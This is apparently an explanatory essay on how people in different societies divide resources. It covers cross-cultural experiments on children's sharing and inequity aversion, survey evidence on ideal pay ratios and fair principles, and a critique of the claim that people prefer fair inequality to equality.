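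*Equity or equality?* (2005) argues that equal division in collectivist cultures is itself a form of equity. If membership and loyalty count as inputs, and all members are equally loyal, equal shares are proportional to input. On this view, the cultures agree in principle, but only because Adams's formula doesn't specify what counts as an input. Someone who accepts the argument still has to decide whether Rosa's larger output or Tess's equal loyalty should determine the bonus.

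Other findings are hard to reconcile with the shared map without further assumptions. Marín's participants applied equity to relatives, friends and strangers alike. Chinese and American employees disagreed about how to distribute socioemotional rewards, even though the relationship, between a business and its employees, was nominally the same. Chinese participants remained more generous than Americans after Hui and colleagues accounted for collectivism. In each case, participants may have seen the relationship in a way the researchers did not measure, but if that explanation is always allowed, no finding could show that the map is wrong.

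The evidence best supports a loose version of the claim that people across cultures apply the same rules of division in the same situations. People in many places seem to connect output with equity, and hardship with need, and nearly everywhere they favour relatives most. Rank fits less well, because some societies treat it as a good reason for a larger share and others do not. How much equality people want in friendly relationships is also uncertain, because many studies that found a preference for it asked participants to divide a reward between themselves and a partner.

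Even if everyone agreed on which principle fits which relationship, people who are related in more than one way could still be unsure which to apply. If Rosa, Sam and Tess are siblings who run a shop together, then under Miller's theory they should divide by need because they are a family and by equity because they are a business. They could pay wages by contribution, and Rosa and Sam could then help Tess with her rent out of their own money, but the three would still have to decide how much of the shop's income to treat as wages.

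## How children in different societies come to share

Studies of adults can show that societies divide money and food by different rules, but they can't easily show where the differences come from. If children everywhere start with similar responses and learn local rules later, young children should behave much alike across societies and differ more as they get older. If young children already differ, either learning begins very early or there is no common starting point.

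### Refusing an unequal share

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. In their inequity game, two children of the same sex and similar age sit opposite each other, and an experimenter puts treats on a tray for each. One child, the actor, then decides for both by pulling a handle. The green handle delivers the treats to both children, and the red one drops them into a bowl in the middle, so neither gets any.

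In half of the 16 rounds, each tray holds one treat. In the other half, some actors have one treat on their tray and their partner has four, while other actors have four and their partner has one. An actor who refuses unequal trays more often than equal ones shows inequity aversion. This aversion is called disadvantageous if she would have received less than her partner and advantageous if she would have received more.

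Children in all seven countries gave up a treat to stop their partner getting more than they did. They did this by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, but only by age 10 in Mexico. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also refused to get more than their partner, and they began doing so several years later, towards the end of childhood.

This delay may arise partly because actors give up more by refusing when they are ahead. An actor who refuses one treat against four loses one treat, while an actor who refuses four against one loses four. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, an actor who is behind refuses if 1 − 3α < 0, so an α above one third is enough. An actor who is ahead refuses if 4 − 3β < 0, which requires a β above 4/3, but β is below 1 by assumption. The model therefore cannot account for the children who turned down the larger share. They may have been following a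 rule, or they may have cared what the other child thought of them.

Blake and colleagues consider two explanations for why children refuse offers that give them less than a partner. Children may have an early sense of fairness that applies only to themselves, or their refusals may have little to do with fairness and serve to keep rivals from getting ahead. Refusing leaves the partner with nothing, and earlier experiments with Western children pointed to spite. If rivalry is the cause, children should start refusing earlier where they compete more. The late start in Mexico fits this prediction, since most pairs in the Maya village already knew each other and may have felt less envy, but this is evidence from only one village.

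To explain why some children refuse to receive more than a peer, they suggest that Western children face more pressure to treat others equally, that parents who encourage independence make children care sooner about their reputation, or that trade with strangers strengthens norms of equal division. Ugandan children also refused, although they lived in small farming villages. Their schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, from whom they could have learned the norm. Testing children elsewhere in Uganda, with similar customs but different schools, would help show whether they did. Children in the other four countries may come to refuse an advantage later, as teenagers or adults.

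### Dividing what two children earned

Children in the inequity game had not earned the treats, so there was no merit-based reason for unequal shares. In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (2015), Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello had pairs of children aged 4 to 11 earn their sweets. The 155 children came from a German suburb, the Haiǁom of Namibia and the Samburu of Kenya. The Haiǁom live partly by gathering and practise demand sharing. The Samburu are herders whose elders hold most of the wealth and power.

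Each child fished for magnetic cubes with a magnetic rod. The researchers had secretly weakened some of the cubes, so that in one condition each child caught six, and in another condition one child caught nine and the other three. In a third condition, the experimenter fished out all 12 cubes and assigned nine to one child and three to the other. The pair then received 12 sweets in a tube, and the experimenter left the children alone to divide them.

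| | German | Haiǁom | Samburu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught 6 and 6: pairs that split the sweets equally | 24 of 26 | 14 of 21 | 6 of 27 |
| Caught 9 and 3: median number of sweets for the child with 9 | 9 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Assigned 9 and 3: pairs that split the sweets equally | 68% | 38% | 35% |

Most German children followed equity exactly. The Haiǁom gave the more successful child slightly more than half. If we treat their division as a weighted average of equity and equality, equity gets a weight of one third (7 = 9w + 6(1 − w)). Samburu pairs often divided the sweets very unequally, but the more successful child got the larger share no more often than expected by chance. When the experimenter had assigned the cubes, the child with nine had no systematic advantage in any group.

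Schäfer and colleagues suggest that Samburu children have little practice in dividing things, because elders make such decisions. One child may also have grabbed the sweets while the other didn't dare object. In some Samburu pairs one child took all 12, which is little evidence of what either child thought fair. Differences in schooling don't explain the order of the three groups, since more Samburu than Haiǁom children were in school, yet the Samburu children took less account of merit. The task also measured only output, so children who wanted to reward effort might have split the sweets equally.

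Engelmann, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of friendship and merit on children's resource allocation*, studied how friendship and merit affected sharing among 432 seven-year-olds in Kenya, China and Germany. In all three countries, children favoured a friend over another child they knew. Children in China and Germany also favoured whoever had worked more, but those in Kenya did not. When the choice was between a friend who had worked less and a non-friend who had worked more, children in every country split about evenly. This is puzzling in Kenya, where most children should have chosen the friend if friendship mattered to them and work didn't. Perhaps some did take effort into account, or chose more or less at random.

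Children outside the West also consider merit when they share. In *Preschoolers' Understanding of Merit in Two Asian Societies*, 81 Chinese and Japanese children with an average age of five used merit to divide the results of joint work. Huppert and colleagues (2019) asked children aged 4 to 11 in 13 countries to divide goods between two imaginary children who differed in wealth, in merit or in whether they were hurt. Across the sample, older children were less likely to insist on equal shares. Huppert and colleagues call all these unequal divisions "equity", but giving more to the poor or injured counts here as division by need. Children from individualist countries departed further from equality than those from collectivist countries when the recipients differed in wealth or merit, but less far when one was hurt. So even in childhood, collectivism isn't linked to a general preference for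 any one of the three rules.

### When children begin to follow local adults

House, Silk and colleagues (2013), in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, studied 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults in six societies, which included foragers, herders and city dwellers. When giving meant keeping less for themselves, children in all six societies gave less as they approached middle childhood, which begins at about seven or eight. After that, children's choices moved towards those of the adults around them, and the societies diverged.

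Children who behave like local adults may be following the adults' norms or responding to the same circumstances. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, therefore measured norms as well as choices. In eight societies, 833 children and 255 adults could keep two rewards, or keep one and give the other to an absent stranger. Before choosing, each participant watched a video of a local adult commenting on the options. All the adult participants and some of the children heard that either choice was OK. In six of the societies, other children heard either that sharing was right and keeping both was wrong, or the reverse.

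A little over half of American adults shared, compared with a fifth of Hadza adults and a fifth of Shuar adults in Ecuador. Adults also said which of the two one-sided messages was more correct. They were more likely to share if they chose the generous message and, separately, if other people in their society did. Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults after about age 8, and the resemblance was statistically reliable from about age 10.

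The videos had large effects. In the researchers' model, the generous message multiplied the odds of sharing by about 4.3, and the selfish message multiplied them by about 0.37. If half the children in a group would share after the neutral message, about 81 per cent would share after the generous one and 27 per cent after the selfish one. Children responded more strongly to the generous message as they got older, over the same years that they became more like local adults. This development looked similar in all six societies.

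House and colleagues conclude that children everywhere develop the same readiness to follow norms, which leads to different behaviour where norms differ. Joan Silk, one of the researchers, says in ASU Now's *Choose the generous reward* (2019) that the way children learn to be good seems to be the same across cultures, although "what it means to be a good person can vary". Some of the children may just have been obeying the adult in the video. The game also cannot separate generosity from equality, because children could share only by splitting the rewards evenly.

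The children in these experiments mostly dealt with people from their own community. Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, asked whether children learn the rules for sharing with outsiders later than the rules for sharing within their own group. They worked in two villages in the Republic of the Congo where BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers live. The BaYaka practise demand sharing. The Bandongo treat goods as a family's private property, share them within the family according to age, gender and kinship, and barter or sell to other families. The two peoples also exchange meat and labour for crops, clothes and other goods.

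Participants chose between keeping two sweets and giving one away, once with a recipient from their own people and once with one from the other. Lew-Levy and colleagues modelled the probability that someone of age *x* shares as

p(x) = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) / (1 + e^(−b(x − a)))

Here p₀ is the starting probability, p₁ is the adult probability, *a* is the age at which a child is halfway between them, and *b* is the speed of the change. The change is 95 per cent complete at about age *a* + 3/*b*, so with *a* = 7 and *b* = 1, children would share almost like adults by age 10.

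The researchers expected children to take longer to learn the rules for outsiders, because children rarely trade or work with the other group before adolescence. Instead, children learned both sets of rules in middle childhood. With about 200 participants, the study could not reliably detect a gap of less than a year, so a short delay remains possible. *How cultural norms shape childhood development* (2026) describes games about sharing, trust, forgiveness and honesty in five other communities, where children also moved towards local values between about 8 and 13.

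In interviews, Bandongo adults mostly said they had learned to share by being told how, and BaYaka adults by watching and imitating others. Lew-Levy and colleagues also collect examples from other ethnographies. San parents in the Kalahari encourage eight-month-old babies when they hand objects to others. The Nayaka of India send small children to other households with plates of food. Aka caregivers in central Africa may withhold food from a child who won't share, or insult or hit the child. So children get plenty of instruction in sharing years before they choose as adults do in the games.

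### From equal shares to merit in adolescence

Children's views of merit can keep changing long after they have begun to follow local norms. In *Fairness and the Development of Inequality Acceptance*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2010) studied Norwegian pupils in grades 5 to 13, aged about 10 to 18. The sample was 486 pupils from 20 schools, according to Live Science's *No Fair! Kids and Adults View Fairness Differently*. For 45 minutes, the pupils could collect points by finding numbers on a screen, or watch videos and play games instead. A random draw then made each pupil's points worth either 0.40 or 0.20 kroner apiece. Each pupil belonged to several pairs and divided the joint earnings of each pair.

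Meritocrats would divide these earnings by points alone, while libertarians would also accept differences due to the price. The researchers estimated how common each view was using much the same method as the 2007 experiment with students.

| Grade | Egalitarian | Meritocrat | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 64% | 5% | 31% |
| 7th | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| 9th | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| 11th | 27% | 40% | 34% |
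| 13th | 22% | 43% | 35% |

The pupils gave away close to 45 per cent on average, with no significant difference between the youngest and the oldest. They began to take efficiency into account later than merit. In a second task, each point a pupil gave away was worth up to four times as much to the recipient. The multiplier hardly changed how much the youngest gave, but boys in the final grade gave 54 per cent of their points when it was four and 37 per cent without a multiplier. The effect on girls was smaller.

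Rewarding the points while ignoring the price takes some mental skill, so brain maturation may partly explain why meritocrats became more common. It does not explain why egalitarians became rarer while libertarians held steady, since both views are easy to apply. Almås and colleagues think social experience also plays a role. One of them told Time that young children seldom get rewards for individual achievement at school and meet more meritocratic institutions as they grow up. The study compared different pupils in each grade rather than following the same ones, and pupils who stay at school until 13th grade may not be typical.

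Few of the young Norwegians were meritocrats, although German children with an average age of seven already divided sweets by output. One possible reason is that the German fishing game had no prices, so meritocrats and libertarians would have divided the sweets in the same way. A child who thinks people should keep what they earn, including gains from lucky prices, would have looked like a meritocrat in Germany and a libertarian in Norway. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since nearly two thirds of the Norwegian fifth graders were egalitarians.

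For their master's thesis, *Inequality acceptance among children*, Rong and Søbstad used a spectator design with nearly 1,700 children in Shanghai and Norway. Most nine-year-olds in both places were egalitarians, and most 17-year-olds were meritocrats. Rong and Søbstad found no systematic difference between the two places in how much inequality children accepted or how much merit mattered to them.

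### Adults deciding for children in Shanghai and Norway

Adults in the same two places disagreed sharply about inequality between children. In *Acceptance of Inequality Between Children*, Cappelen, Falch and colleagues (2025) let more than 6,000 adults redistribute money within pairs of real children who had done the same task. Only one child in each pair had received money, through either luck or merit. The children were 5, 9, 13 or 17 years old.

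When dividing children's earnings, adults in Shanghai left twice as much inequality as adults in Norway. Only 19 per cent of the Shanghai adults equalised the earnings completely, compared with 62 per cent of the Norwegians. Urban reports that income, education and being a parent did not explain the difference. In both places, adults accepted more inequality when the children were older and when it came from merit, although merit made a bigger difference in Norway. They also accepted less inequality between children than between adults.

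Many adults, especially in Shanghai, agreed that children should learn that life is not always fair, and those who agreed more strongly left more inequality. So an adult who leaves a child with nothing as a lesson may think the result is unfair. The question came after the decision, so some people may also have used their answers to justify what they had just done. Still, wanting to teach a lesson may be another reason why the adults' choices in the thesis differed so much more than the children's, since children dividing money between peers have no particular reason to teach them one.

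The contrast could also mean that views in Shanghai and Norway diverge after people leave school, or that younger generations have more similar views than older ones. Children in the two places grow up under different rules. Shanghai has academic rankings and elite sports programmes for young children, while Norwegian schools give no grades before the eighth year. If such institutions strongly shaped views of merit, the 17-year-olds should have differed more than the thesis suggests they did.

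### How much is there from the start?

Western infants tend to look longer at an unequal division than at an equal one, which researchers take as a sign of surprise. Some conclude that humans have an innate expectation of equality. Meristo and Zeidler (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution*, showed 54 infants aged 12 to 20 months a cartoon in which a circle divides two strawberries between two triangles, giving either one to each or both to the same triangle. Swedish infants looked longer at the unequal division and Samburu infants at the equal one. Infants from the Kikuyu, a Kenyan people with less strict hierarchies than the Samburu, looked at both for about the same time.

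If this result holds up, infants' expectations of equality depend on what they see around them in their first year or two. But each infant saw only one of the two endings, so some averages come from about eight children. Infants also sometimes look longer at what they expect when a task is difficult, and this one may have been difficult for Samburu infants, who rarely see cartoons. Even if the difference is reliable, it shows what infants expect people to do, which may have little to do with what they will later think is right.

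Unfamiliar tasks could distort the results for older children too. Lew-Levy and colleagues tried to avoid this by using real sweets instead of tokens and letting shy children answer by pointing. *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality* reports that even adults respond differently to a children's task depending on the reward, although Blake and colleagues found the same pattern with more and less valuable treats. Small samples are harder to avoid. Only 45 Haiǁom children of the right age were available in the community that Schäfer and colleagues visited. The samples from the seven countries in the inequity game included no foragers or herders.

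Despite these weaknesses, several teams using different games found that children's willingness to give up some of their own share diverges between societies in middle childhood, so learned rules probably account for much of the difference. The early responses common to children across societies are narrower than any of the three principles. A child who gets one treat while her partner gets four could object on grounds of equality, of equity if they did the same work, or of need if they are equally hungry. Her objection doesn't show which principle she would apply if her partner had worked harder or missed breakfast.

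Schooling complicates comparisons between societies, because children who attend school may learn the school's rules for sharing as well as their community's. Schooling also provides some of the best evidence that children learn such rules. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* cites an experiment that randomly assigned children to a preschool. By middle childhood, those who had attended were more egalitarian than those who hadn't.

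## What surveys say about fair principles and ideal pay gaps

Researchers can also ask adults directly what makes a society fair. In 2018 and 2019, interviewers for the European Social Survey, which questions representative samples of Europeans every two years, asked people how far they agreed that a society is fair when:

- income and wealth are equally distributed among all people (equality)
- hard-working people earn more than others (equity)
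- it looks after the poor and needy, whatever they give back (need)
- people from high-status families enjoy privileges (entitlement, which here means inherited rank rather than Nozick's idea of legitimate acquisition)

The European Social Survey's *Justice and Fairness in Europe* gives results for 27 countries. Agreement with equity ranged from almost 70 per cent in the Czech Republic to over 90 per cent in Austria. The Czech Republic was the only country where fewer than half of respondents agreed with need. Entitlement had little support anywhere; the highest share was 30 per cent, in Slovakia. Countries differed most over equality, which had the agreement of 23 per cent of respondents in Norway and 78 per cent in Portugal.

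Almost 70 per cent or more of respondents in every country supported equity, so nearly half of Portuguese respondents must have agreed with both equality and equity. The two statements conflict if taken literally, because hard workers cannot earn more than others if everyone has the same income. Some people may have understood "equally distributed" to mean only that there are no huge gaps. Van Hootegem (2022), in *Balancing equality, equity and need*, notes that strictly equal incomes are not very popular, which fits this reading. Equity and need are easier to combine, because a society can pay people for their work and also guarantee a minimum, as most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose.

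In *Cross-National Configurations of Distributive Justice Preferences*, Van Hootegem's preliminary analysis of six of the countries found four groups of respondents. One supported equity and need, one equality and need, one equity alone, and one all three principles. Van Hootegem, Abts and Meuleman point out in *Differentiated distributive justice preferences?* that people may also prefer different principles for different goods. *Equity, equality, or need?* (2013), a study of unemployment benefits and pensions, found that better-off Europeans preferred equity to equality, while worse-off ones were more in favour of need.

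The low figure for equality in Norway fits the results of the 60-country experiment, after which Bertil Tungodden called the country meritocratic rather than egalitarian. Adriaans and Fourré (2022) suggest in *Basic social justice orientations* that people may also endorse whichever principle would correct the inequalities they see around them. This could help explain the Norwegian figure, since incomes there are already fairly equal. Agreement with equality and need was higher in countries with more unemployment, whereas Fischer, Smith and colleagues found the reverse for rewards within organisations.

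The answers are only a rough guide to what a person believes. When people in Estonia, Great Britain and Slovenia answered twice, about six months apart, only 45 to 56 per cent chose the same one of the five answers to a given statement both times. The equity statement also leaves out how much more hard workers should earn, so someone who would pay them 5 per cent more and someone who would pay them five times as much can both agree strongly.

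### Asking for the size of the gap

Michael Norton and Dan Ariely asked more than 5,000 Americans how wealth was divided among five equal groups of households, from richest to poorest, and how it should be. In *Building a Better America* (2011), they reported that the richest fifth owned about 84 per cent of the wealth. Respondents put the figure at 59 per cent on average and wanted it to be 32. Norton and Ariely also showed people unlabelled pie charts, and 92 per cent preferred one based on Sweden to one based on the United States. (The Swedish chart showed income, which people divide more equally than wealth almost everywhere, so the contrast was larger than a comparison of wealth would have shown.)

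Kiatpongsan and Norton (2014), in *How Much (More) Should CEOs Make?*, turned to pay. They used answers from 55,238 people in 40 countries to the 2009 round of the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes ask the same questions in many countries. Respondents said how much they thought the chairman of a large national company and an unskilled factory worker earned, and then how much each should earn. Kiatpongsan and Norton calculated two ratios for each person:

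estimated ratio = what the chairman earns / what the worker earns

ideal ratio = what the chairman should earn / what the worker should earn

The figures below are medians, because a few people gave extremely high answers. Across all respondents, the median estimate of the pay ratio was 10.0 and the median ideal was 4.6. Danes gave the lowest figures, estimating a ratio of 3.7 and preferring 2.0. South Koreans gave the highest estimate, 41.7, and Taiwanese respondents gave the highest ideal, 20.0. The ideal was below the estimate in all 40 countries.

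Americans estimated that the heads of large companies earned about 30 times as much as workers and wanted the ratio to be about 7, while the actual ratio was 354. The actual ratio compares the heads of 500 large listed companies with average workers, which doesn't exactly match the survey question, but this difference probably cannot explain a tenfold error. People underestimated the gap in all 16 countries for which Kiatpongsan and Norton had data on actual pay.

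People who disagreed about whether income differences in their country were too large seemed to want the same pay ratio. Those who strongly agreed that the differences were too large estimated the actual ratio at 12.5 and wanted 4.7, while those who strongly disagreed estimated 6.7 and wanted 4.8. If we take these figures at face value, the two groups have the same standard and disagree only about how large the pay gap is.

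### Why the ideal follows the estimate

Respondents say what pay would be ideal just after estimating actual pay. People who are unsure of a number tend to start from one they already have in mind and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. There are also good reasons to start from current pay, which may indicate, for example, how hard a post is to fill. For 16 years, the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's paid no one more than five times its lowest wage, but it dropped the rule in 1995 when it couldn't find a chief executive willing to accept it.

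Suppose Maya and Leo both think that the chairman should earn half as much as he does and the worker a fifth more.

| | Maya | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the chairman earns | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Thinks the worker earns | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Estimated ratio | 40 | 8 |
| Chairman should earn | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Worker should earn | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Ideal ratio | 16.7 | 3.3 |

Maya's ideal ratio is five times Leo's, but they want the same changes. If both learned that the chairman earned $10 million and still wanted to halve his pay, each would have an ideal ratio of 167. In that case, neither 3.3 nor 16.7 is a good measure of how much inequality they think is fair.

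Maya and Leo may never have thought about a ratio. People tend to notice absolute amounts and neglect the proportion between them, a tendency called ratio bias. Once Maya has halved the chairman's pay, the extra $5,000 for the worker lowers the ratio from 20 to 16.7. Taking another $83,000 from the chairman would have the same effect, but it sounds like a much bigger change.

Pedersen and Mutz (2018), in *Attitudes Toward Economic Inequality*, tested for anchoring and ratio bias using the 40-country data and an experiment in the United States. They found that these effects influenced ideal pay ratios many times more than people's basic political leanings did, and concluded that the apparent agreement on ideal pay is illusory.

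Their objection suggests another explanation for the similar ideals of people who disagree about income differences. One group may want a much larger change but start from a higher estimate. Its ideal ratio of 4.7 is 62 per cent below its estimate of 12.5, while the other group's ideal of 4.8 is only 28 per cent below its estimate of 6.7. Ideal ratios also hardly varied with people's principles about pay. The median was 4.8 among those who thought it essential that pay depend on how hard someone works, and 5.0 among the few who thought this didn't matter at all.

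Kimmo Eriksson and Brent Simpson made a similar objection to the wealth study. An equal division gives each fifth of households 20 per cent of the wealth, so people may start from 20 and not move far enough. Someone who gives the richest fifth 40 per cent and the poorest fifth 5 per cent implies that the average rich household should own eight times as much as the average poor one. Asked for average amounts in dollars, the same person might say $2 million and $20,000, a ratio of 100. Eriksson and Simpson found that people gave much more unequal answers when asked about averages, both for the distribution they thought existed and for the one they wanted. After the researchers explained how the two questions were connected, most respondents said that the typical answers about averages better reflected their views.

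### Does the wish survive a better question?

Norton and Ariely replied in 2013 that Americans wanted less inequality than they thought existed, however the question was asked. Anchoring also cannot easily explain why people want a smaller gap, because it pulls their ideal towards their estimate of the actual gap. It mainly casts doubt on the size of the ideal gap, since most people's estimates are far too low and may pull their ideals down too.

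Other methods avoid asking people for separate salaries or percentages. *Political polarization, wage inequality and preferences for redistribution* (2025) describes a tool that lets participants draw one chart of the wages they think full-time workers in their country earn and another of the wages they would prefer. ZNetwork's *Revealing the wage gap makes far right voters much more supportive of redistribution* reports that people in six countries greatly underestimated wage inequality, and that nearly everyone, on the left and the right, wanted less of it. This evidence makes it unlikely that the wish for smaller gaps comes only from one badly designed question.

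### The 2019 round

The International Social Survey Programme most recently asked about inequality in 2019. In *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, Bechert and Osberg (2026) analysed the answers of 51,582 people in 34 countries. On average across countries, 81.5 per cent agreed that income differences in their own country were too large. The figure was 71 per cent in the United States and 66 per cent in Norway. But Norwegian incomes are much more equal, so an American who agreed and a Norwegian who disagreed could have wanted the same distribution.

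The table shows how respondents within some of the countries differed on the ideal ratio of a chairman's pay to a factory worker's. For example, 80 per cent of respondents gave a ratio at or below the 80th percentile.

| | 25th percentile | Median | 80th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Denmark | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| Great Britain | 3.0 | 5.0 | 11.1 | 20.8 |
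| Germany | 3.2 | 5.3 | 16.7 | 41.7 |
| United States | 2.9 | 6.3 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| India | 5.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 30.4 |
| South Africa | 5.0 | 8.9 | 18.3 | 32.9 |
| Taiwan | 7.1 | 16.7 | 48.0 | 142.9 |

Bechert and Osberg warn against treating a country's average answer as a value its people share. Suppose that in one country 90 people out of 100 want a pay ratio of 5 and the other ten want 20, while in another country 90 want 5 and ten want 100. The averages are 6.5 and 14.5, even though most people in both countries want the same ratio. They report a similar pattern in the real data. Differences between countries account for only 4.9 per cent of the variation in ideal ratios, and most of the rest comes from the fifth of people in each country who accept the largest gaps.

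The warning applies less to Kiatpongsan and Norton, who used medians. A few extreme answers can also make differences between countries look trivial in Bechert and Osberg's own figure, because their measure squares each answer's distance from the average and they kept ratios as high as 10,000. The medians still range from 2.0 in Norway to 16.7 in Taiwan. Bechert and Osberg call most such differences small because they compare them with actual pay. In 2024, the median chief executive of a listed American company earned about 372 times as much as a typical production worker. But a typical American still accepts almost three times the gap a typical Dane does.

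Answers about other jobs give a better reason to doubt that each nation has a general tolerance for inequality. Danes and Americans both thought a cabinet minister should earn 2.5 times as much as a factory worker, whereas South Africans said ten times. The Taiwanese, who accepted by far the largest gap for a chairman, wanted a minister to earn only five times as much as a worker. In nearly every country, the median respondent wanted roughly equal pay for shop assistants and factory workers. People seem to judge particular jobs, and perhaps the people who hold them, as well as inequality itself.

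### The ideal gap in money

In almost every country, fewer than 5 per cent of respondents thought the chairman should earn no more than the worker. Some psychologists cite results like these to argue that people prefer some inequality.

In the European survey, people in countries with wider earnings gaps judged the lowest full-time pay more unfair, but their views of the highest pay were much the same as elsewhere. Many may therefore care more about raising low pay than about cutting high pay. But raising low pay alone would not be enough to reach the ratios they name. The median American chief executive in Bechert and Osberg's data received $16.2 million, so a factory worker would have to earn about $2.6 million a year to bring the ratio down to 6.3.

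People may also reject a law that would enforce the pay ratio they prefer. In 2013, about 65 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to limit the highest salary in a company to 12 times the lowest. Yet in 2019, more than 80 per cent of Swiss respondents named an ideal ratio below 12. Those who voted against the limit may have feared that companies would leave, or thought that the state should not set salaries.

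Stated ideals also vary widely within a single country. If an American production worker earns $43,750, the median in 2024, the chairman would earn about $127,000 a year at the 25th percentile of Americans' ideal ratios, $276,000 at the median and about $2.2 million at the 90th percentile. All three amounts are far below what chief executives receive, so people who want any of them can agree that the gap is too large. But if a company cut its chief executive's pay from $16 million to $2 million without changing the worker's wage, nearly nine in ten Americans would still have named a smaller gap as fair.

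## The claim that people want fair inequality, not equality

Hardly anyone in the pay surveys wanted a chairman and a factory worker to earn the same, but most people wanted a smaller gap than the one they saw. In their 2017 article *Why People Prefer Unequal Societies*, the psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argued that people are bothered by unfairness rather than inequality itself. The Washington Examiner's *Study finds people are bothered by economic unfairness, not inequality* quotes their claim that "people prefer fair inequality over unfair equality".

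Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When researchers ask people to describe an ideal society, they choose one with some inequality.
2. When people in laboratory studies insist on equal shares, nobody has a better claim than anyone else.
3. When someone does have a better claim, people favour unequal shares.
4. So what troubles people is unfairness, not inequality itself.

The argument would explain why children share so equally while adults prefer unequal societies. FEE, an American free-market foundation, describes this contrast in its commentary on the article. The argument has also appealed to opponents of redistribution, as the title of the IEA's *The Left is wrong* suggests.

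### Testing the premises

Surveys support the first premise for income and wealth. Macchia and Ariely (2021) point out that studies of ideal distributions have looked only at wealth, so people might want more equality in other goods, such as health care. People can also want some inequality and still dislike it. Someone who would accept a pay ratio of 20 if she cared only about rewarding work might settle on 5 because she also values equality.

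The second premise is right about the early games, in which players divided windfalls. But an equal split of a windfall doesn't show whether people dislike inequality itself.

The third premise needs evidence on how the same person responds to different claims. In most large spectator experiments, each person made only one decision, but in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, Harrs and Sterba (2025) had 1,975 Americans make two. Each spectator saw one worker with $4 and another with nothing, once because of a lottery and once because the first had been more productive. Each time, the spectator could transfer any amount between the workers.

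| Transfer after the lottery | Transfer to the less productive worker | Type | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | less than $2 | meritocrat | 50% |
| $2 | $2 | egalitarian | 12% |
| $0 | $0 | libertarian | 5% |
| any other combination | | none of these | 33% |

At least half of these Americans therefore accepted more inequality when one worker had a better claim. Some of the unclassified third did too, such as anyone who transferred $1.50 after the lottery but only $1 to the less productive worker. But about one in eight split the money equally both times, which contradicts the third premise unless they thought productivity gave no one a better claim.

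Even if all three premises were true of everyone, the conclusion would not follow, because people can object to both unfairness and inequality. To show that inequality itself doesn't trouble people, researchers would have to find that they have no preference between a large gap and a small one when they consider both equally fair.

### What "fair" has to mean

Steven Pinker's summary of the thesis, quoted in Managerial Econ's *Revealed Preference* (2025), lists inequalities that people accept as fair, including bonuses for harder workers, more generous helpers and the winners of an impartial lottery. With a list this broad, a spectator who lets a lottery winner keep the money can be described as accepting fair inequality, and one who takes half of it away as rejecting unfair inequality. Both choices fit the thesis, so whether it can be wrong depends on what "fair" means.

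| Meaning of "fair" | Choices that would count against the thesis | Who makes them |
|---|---|---|
| whatever the person choosing accepts | none | nobody |
| earned by performance | accepting gains from luck, or rejecting gains from performance | libertarians and egalitarians |
| produced by an honest procedure | taking money from the winner of an honest lottery or contest | meritocrats and egalitarians |

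The thesis is trivially true under the first meaning, because it amounts to saying that people accept the inequalities they accept. Under either of the other meanings, it is a substantive claim, and it is false of many people. In the 60-country experiment, only a little over a third of people were meritocrats, and about as many were libertarians.

Economists face the same choice when they measure unfairness instead of inequality. Almås and colleagues describe indices that compare each person's income with a fair income, which is based on factors that economists choose, such as hours worked, education or occupation. In Norway, unfairness rose between 1986 and 2005 for every set of factors the researchers considered relevant, so the choice did not affect the conclusion. Where different sets give different trends, a government can't decide which to use just by aiming for fairness.

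Choices based on need also pose a problem for the thesis. In the vitamin problem, most people divided the fruit unequally so that both men would get the same amount of the vitamin. A larger bonus for a better worker, by contrast, is meant to leave her better off than her colleague. Both choices count as a preference for unequal shares, but only the bonus suggests that people want some to end up better off than others.

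The philosopher Chris Bertram objected to the article on similar grounds in *The poverty of psychology* (2017), arguing that equality, properly understood, already allows for differences in need and choice. For example, someone with an unusually unpleasant job may need higher pay to be as well off as everyone else. Bertram thinks the psychologists refuted a crude idea of equality and called a more sensible one "fairness". Some readers replied that outside philosophy, most people who talk about inequality mean differences in money. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters for interpreting the evidence, because someone who rejects equal pay may still want people to be equally well off.

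Rewarding merit can also involve two principles that conflict. Dwenger, Sjursen and Vietz (2024), in *What is fair?*, distinguish paying equal performers equally from paying better performers more. Suppose two employees did equally well, a third did worse, and the employer has one indivisible bonus. Giving it to one of the top two treats equal performers unequally, but giving it to nobody means the better performers earn no more than the worst. In a large American experiment, people differed widely over which principle should come first, and paid substantial sums of their own to have their preferred principle applied. Republicans were more likely to insist that better performers earn more. A general preference for fair inequality over unfair equality would not predict this much disagreement.

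### Beliefs about why the rich are rich

If people object to unfairness, their attitudes should depend on how they think the rich got their money. For *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) asked more than 26,000 people in 60 countries whether a main reason the rich are richer than the poor is that they have been more selfish. Stockholm University's *Strong Belief that the Rich are Rich due to Selfishness* reports that 52 per cent agreed. Agreement was strongest in India and Pakistan and weakest in the United States and Canada. It was stronger in countries with more corruption, where the belief may well be accurate. People who held it were more likely to call inequality in their country unfair and to want the government to reduce it.

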